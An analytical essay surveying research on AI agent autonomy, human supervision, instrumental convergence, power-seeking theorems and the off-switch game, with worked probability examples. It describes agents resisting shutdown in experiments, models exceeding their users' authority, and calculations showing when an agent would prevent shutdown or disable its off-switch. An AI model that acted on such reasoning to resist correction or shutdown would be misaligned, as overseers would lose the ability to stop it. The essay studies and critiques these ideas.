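David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make a well-known case for reducing the dependence in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that even unlimited human data would not contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

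Silver and Sutton think human feedback has a similar limit. A rater who judges a recipe by reading it may mark down a good cake that sounds odd, so a model trained on such ratings can't learn anything its raters fail to appreciate. They would instead use grounded rewards, which depend on what happens afterwards, such as whether people enjoyed eating the cake. They would also let models abandon human ways of reasoning. An agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.

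The machine would therefore take over most of the data, the feedback and the methods of thought, while people would still set the goals. This would give it much more operational autonomy but very little goal autonomy. For example, if a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step counts, and would adjust the mix of measures if the user was dissatisfied.

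Grounded rewards are still proxies, however. A drug could lower a person's heart rate, and so improve the reward, without making the person fitter. Silver and Sutton expect users' reactions to correct such errors, but this works only if users notice them in time. They concede that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that stop thinking in human ways may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety advantages. An agent that learns continually could notice that it was causing distress and change course, and because real-world trials take time, they might limit how fast AI could improve itself.

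The mathematical results of 2026 partly support their argument. Models that started from human writing proved things nobody had known, so starting there evidently doesn't prevent discovery. Silver and Sutton could reply that training against verifiers, a simple form of learning from experience, took the models further than the writing could. Giving the same hard problems to a model with this training and one without it would test that reply.

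### Systems that keep producing something new

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, would hand over more, including much of the choice of what to work on. They call a system open-ended, for a particular observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's average error in predicting product number $T$ after studying the first $t$ products. The products are novel if a harder one to predict always comes along later:

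$$\text{for every } T>t \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T)$$

They are learnable if studying more of them always helps, so that $\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T)$ whenever $t<t'<T$.

A television showing static fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of static has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to an unrelated channel fails the second. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended either, because an observer could in principle learn everything in it. Novelty can also run out when people design the tasks. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its behaviour began to show less novelty after about a month.

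Hughes and colleagues want models to propose tasks, set their own goals, criticise their own work and help judge what is interesting. People would remain as observers. If they could no longer follow what a system produced, it would by definition stop being open-ended for them, but it could keep running without them. The researchers treat control as an unsolved problem because these systems often have no clear objective that a designer could change and are "increasingly unpredictable by design".

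The paper's title is about what superhuman intelligence needs, not autonomy. For example, a coding agent can work alone for hours on routine repairs without producing anything that would surprise a programmer.

### Keeping people in control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examine what happens to fourteen values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, as users give up control. They conclude that the risks to people grow with autonomy and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Errors can compound over many steps, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

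The people in that example could help because they had independent evidence to check. A supervisor who sees only an agent's summary of its own work has much less evidence for judging that work.

The argument also depends on what counts as full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their ranking of agents puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top. The agent that fixed the invoice test is fully autonomous by the ranking but not by the definition, because it needed permission for some actions and could write only to certain folders. The paper's analysis also finds that assistance, efficiency and relevance can improve as autonomy rises, so the claim of "no clear benefit" is plausible only for the last step, in which people give up control completely.

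*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let an agent that only operates a calculator run unsupervised. The essay proposes that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest of five levels of autonomy at which each agent may operate. Giving an agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting would mean renewing its certificate.

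More human involvement isn't always safer, though. The essay warns that users who lose interest may approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this. It also accepts that users can make the result worse when the material is too complex for them.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest using a model's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal, and then adjusting the model to raise or lower each one. Regulators could set different limits for different uses, and insurers could charge more for riskier settings. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the method. Persistence may also be hard to separate from competence, since a coding agent that gives up easily will fix fewer bugs.

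### An AI that answers questions and doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system with no goals of its own to pursue in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that produces theories to explain observations and another that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues argue that because the likelihood of losing control of superintelligent agents is unknown and the possible harm is extreme, developers should take precautions before building them.

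Under the proposal, developers would reduce the system's dependence on people by not training it to imitate or please them, because Bengio and colleagues think both can teach a model to deceive. But people would still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

The dependence would also be fairly easy to remove. Someone could ask the system how to reach a goal, follow its advice, report what happened and ask again. A short program could run the same loop, much as the scaffold does for a coding agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and would rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent it.

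### What supervision costs

Keeping people involved also costs money. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful, $q$ the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from a harmful action and $k$ the cost of a review. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,L>k$$

It makes sense for a person to review an AI agent's large payments and permanent deletions, but not every file it opens. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, reviewing an action that could cause a $1,000 loss saves an average of 5 cents. That is less than the 33 cents a 20-second review might cost. If the possible loss is $1 million, the review saves an average of $50. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since in Anthropic's usage data they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often than newer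 users.

Competition makes supervision harder to maintain, because a company that lets its agents run unattended keeps the savings while other people may bear some of the losses. Bengio and colleagues expect rivalry between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems, and think only global coordination can prevent this. They hope that a safe alternative with many of the same benefits would make agreement easier. Such an alternative seems more realistic for scientific research than for repairing software or placing orders, where customers pay for the action itself.

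### Whether goals from people keep a system under control

Roitblat says that systems so dependent on people "cannot escape control". If that were true, supervision would matter much less. The theory of instrumental subgoals suggests that such systems may have a reason to try to escape it.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that rational agents would adopt some of the same subgoals because these make success more likely, as *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Nick Bostrom later developed the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis". *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces his list of such subgoals, which are preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the point about survival with the line "you can't fetch the coffee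 if you're dead".

Suppose the coding agent has a 90% chance of fixing the invoice test if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that someone will shut it down first. Its chance of success is then 81%, and preventing the shutdown would raise it to 90%. An agent that cared only about fixing the test would therefore have a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though the programmer supplied that goal.

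*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which agents resisted being turned off under adversarial conditions. Chin attributes this resistance to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an ideal agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

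A small example shows what "most" means here. An agent must end up in one of four states and stay there. One is being switched off, and the other three are available only if it stays on. Four different rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. The switched-off state gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters of the total.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that more symmetries of this kind can strengthen the tendency to seek power. It suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately Pac-Man's best option.

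These results show that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any built-in drive to survive. But the main theorems assume an agent that acts optimally in a simplified world with a finite number of states. They also rely on counting possible reward functions, regardless of which ones training is likely to produce. Developers don't assign rewards at random, and could in principle give the highest reward to being switched off. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power. Keeping options open is also very different from taking power away from people.

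### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claims that many agents will pursue it and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He argues that the first claim doesn't establish the other two, because agents usually have several goals. For instance, money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

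Thorstad also doubts that developers will build systems with goals bad enough to support the third claim. He gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer is weak evidence of how it would act. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, newer models exceeded their users' authority in about a fifth of runs. Those results don't establish the third claim either, because posting private code on a forum is far less serious than seizing power over humanity.

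The evidence that agents would seek their own survival is weaker still. *The Veto Variable* cites an analysis by the philosopher Gallow, who found a bias towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open. But he concluded that we should not consider an agent more likely than not to choose what promotes its own survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that the idea may predict little, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

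*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that giving an agent negative feedback for seeking power could inadvertently reward it for seeking power discreetly.

People can give an AI agent its goal and still lose control of it, though getting its goal from people doesn't make that likely. The risk depends more on what the agent can do, what else it values and whether it has a reason to accept correction.

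### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions that would give an agent a reason to let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the person always judges correctly, the robot's three choices have these average values:

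$$\begin{aligned}
\text{act} &= 0.6(10)+0.4(-20)=-2\\
\text{switch off} &= 0\\
\text{defer} &= 0.6(10)+0.4(0)=6
\end{aligned}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who will stop its action only when the action would do harm, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision gives the robot information about its objective. Silver and Sutton rely on a similar idea when they propose adjusting a reward if people show concern.

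Real people make mistakes, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. (In the original model, mistakes are less likely when more is at stake.) Deferring is then worth

$$0.7(0.6)(10)+0.3(0.4)(-20)=4.2-2.4=1.8$$

Deferring is still the best choice until the person errs about 43% of the time. But a robot that is certain the action is worth +10 should act without deferring. It gets 10 by acting and only 7 by deferring, because it expects the person to block a good action 30% of the time. The table shows how the best choice changes with the robot's confidence when the person errs 30% of the time.

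| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 0 | −2.1 | Switch off |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 1.8 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 5.7 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 | Act |

The robot defers only if its probability is between about 0.46 and 0.82. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave its off-switch alone when the person is fallible. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, since at a probability of 0.9 the robot in the example has some doubt but acts anyway.

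A machine is sometimes right to ignore a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't rely on making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then couldn't choose useful actions to propose.

### Where the model fails

In the game, the robot already aims at what is best for the person, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice. If training has taught a coding agent to care only about passing tests, a veto gives it no information about its objective and only obstructs it. A reward-seeking model would defer only if it expected the grader to reward deference.

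The robot may also be overconfident. If it estimates a 0.9 probability that the action is good when the true probability is 0.6, it expects to gain 7 by acting but loses 2 on average. The coding agents that failed to notice missing information made a similar mistake.

In the game, the robot makes one decision and can learn about its objective only from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable its off-switch, investigate and then decide. In the example, a completely reliable investigation would be worth 6, compared with 1.8 for deferring to the person who errs 30% of the time. An agent that became better at working out what people want would therefore have less reason to let them stop it. This could be dangerous if the agent overestimated how well it understood them.

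The model also leaves out the burden of each question on the person's time and attention. If that burden exceeds 1.8, the robot should switch itself off instead of asking. If the person has stopped reading the requests and approves everything, deferring is worth −2, the same as acting without permission.
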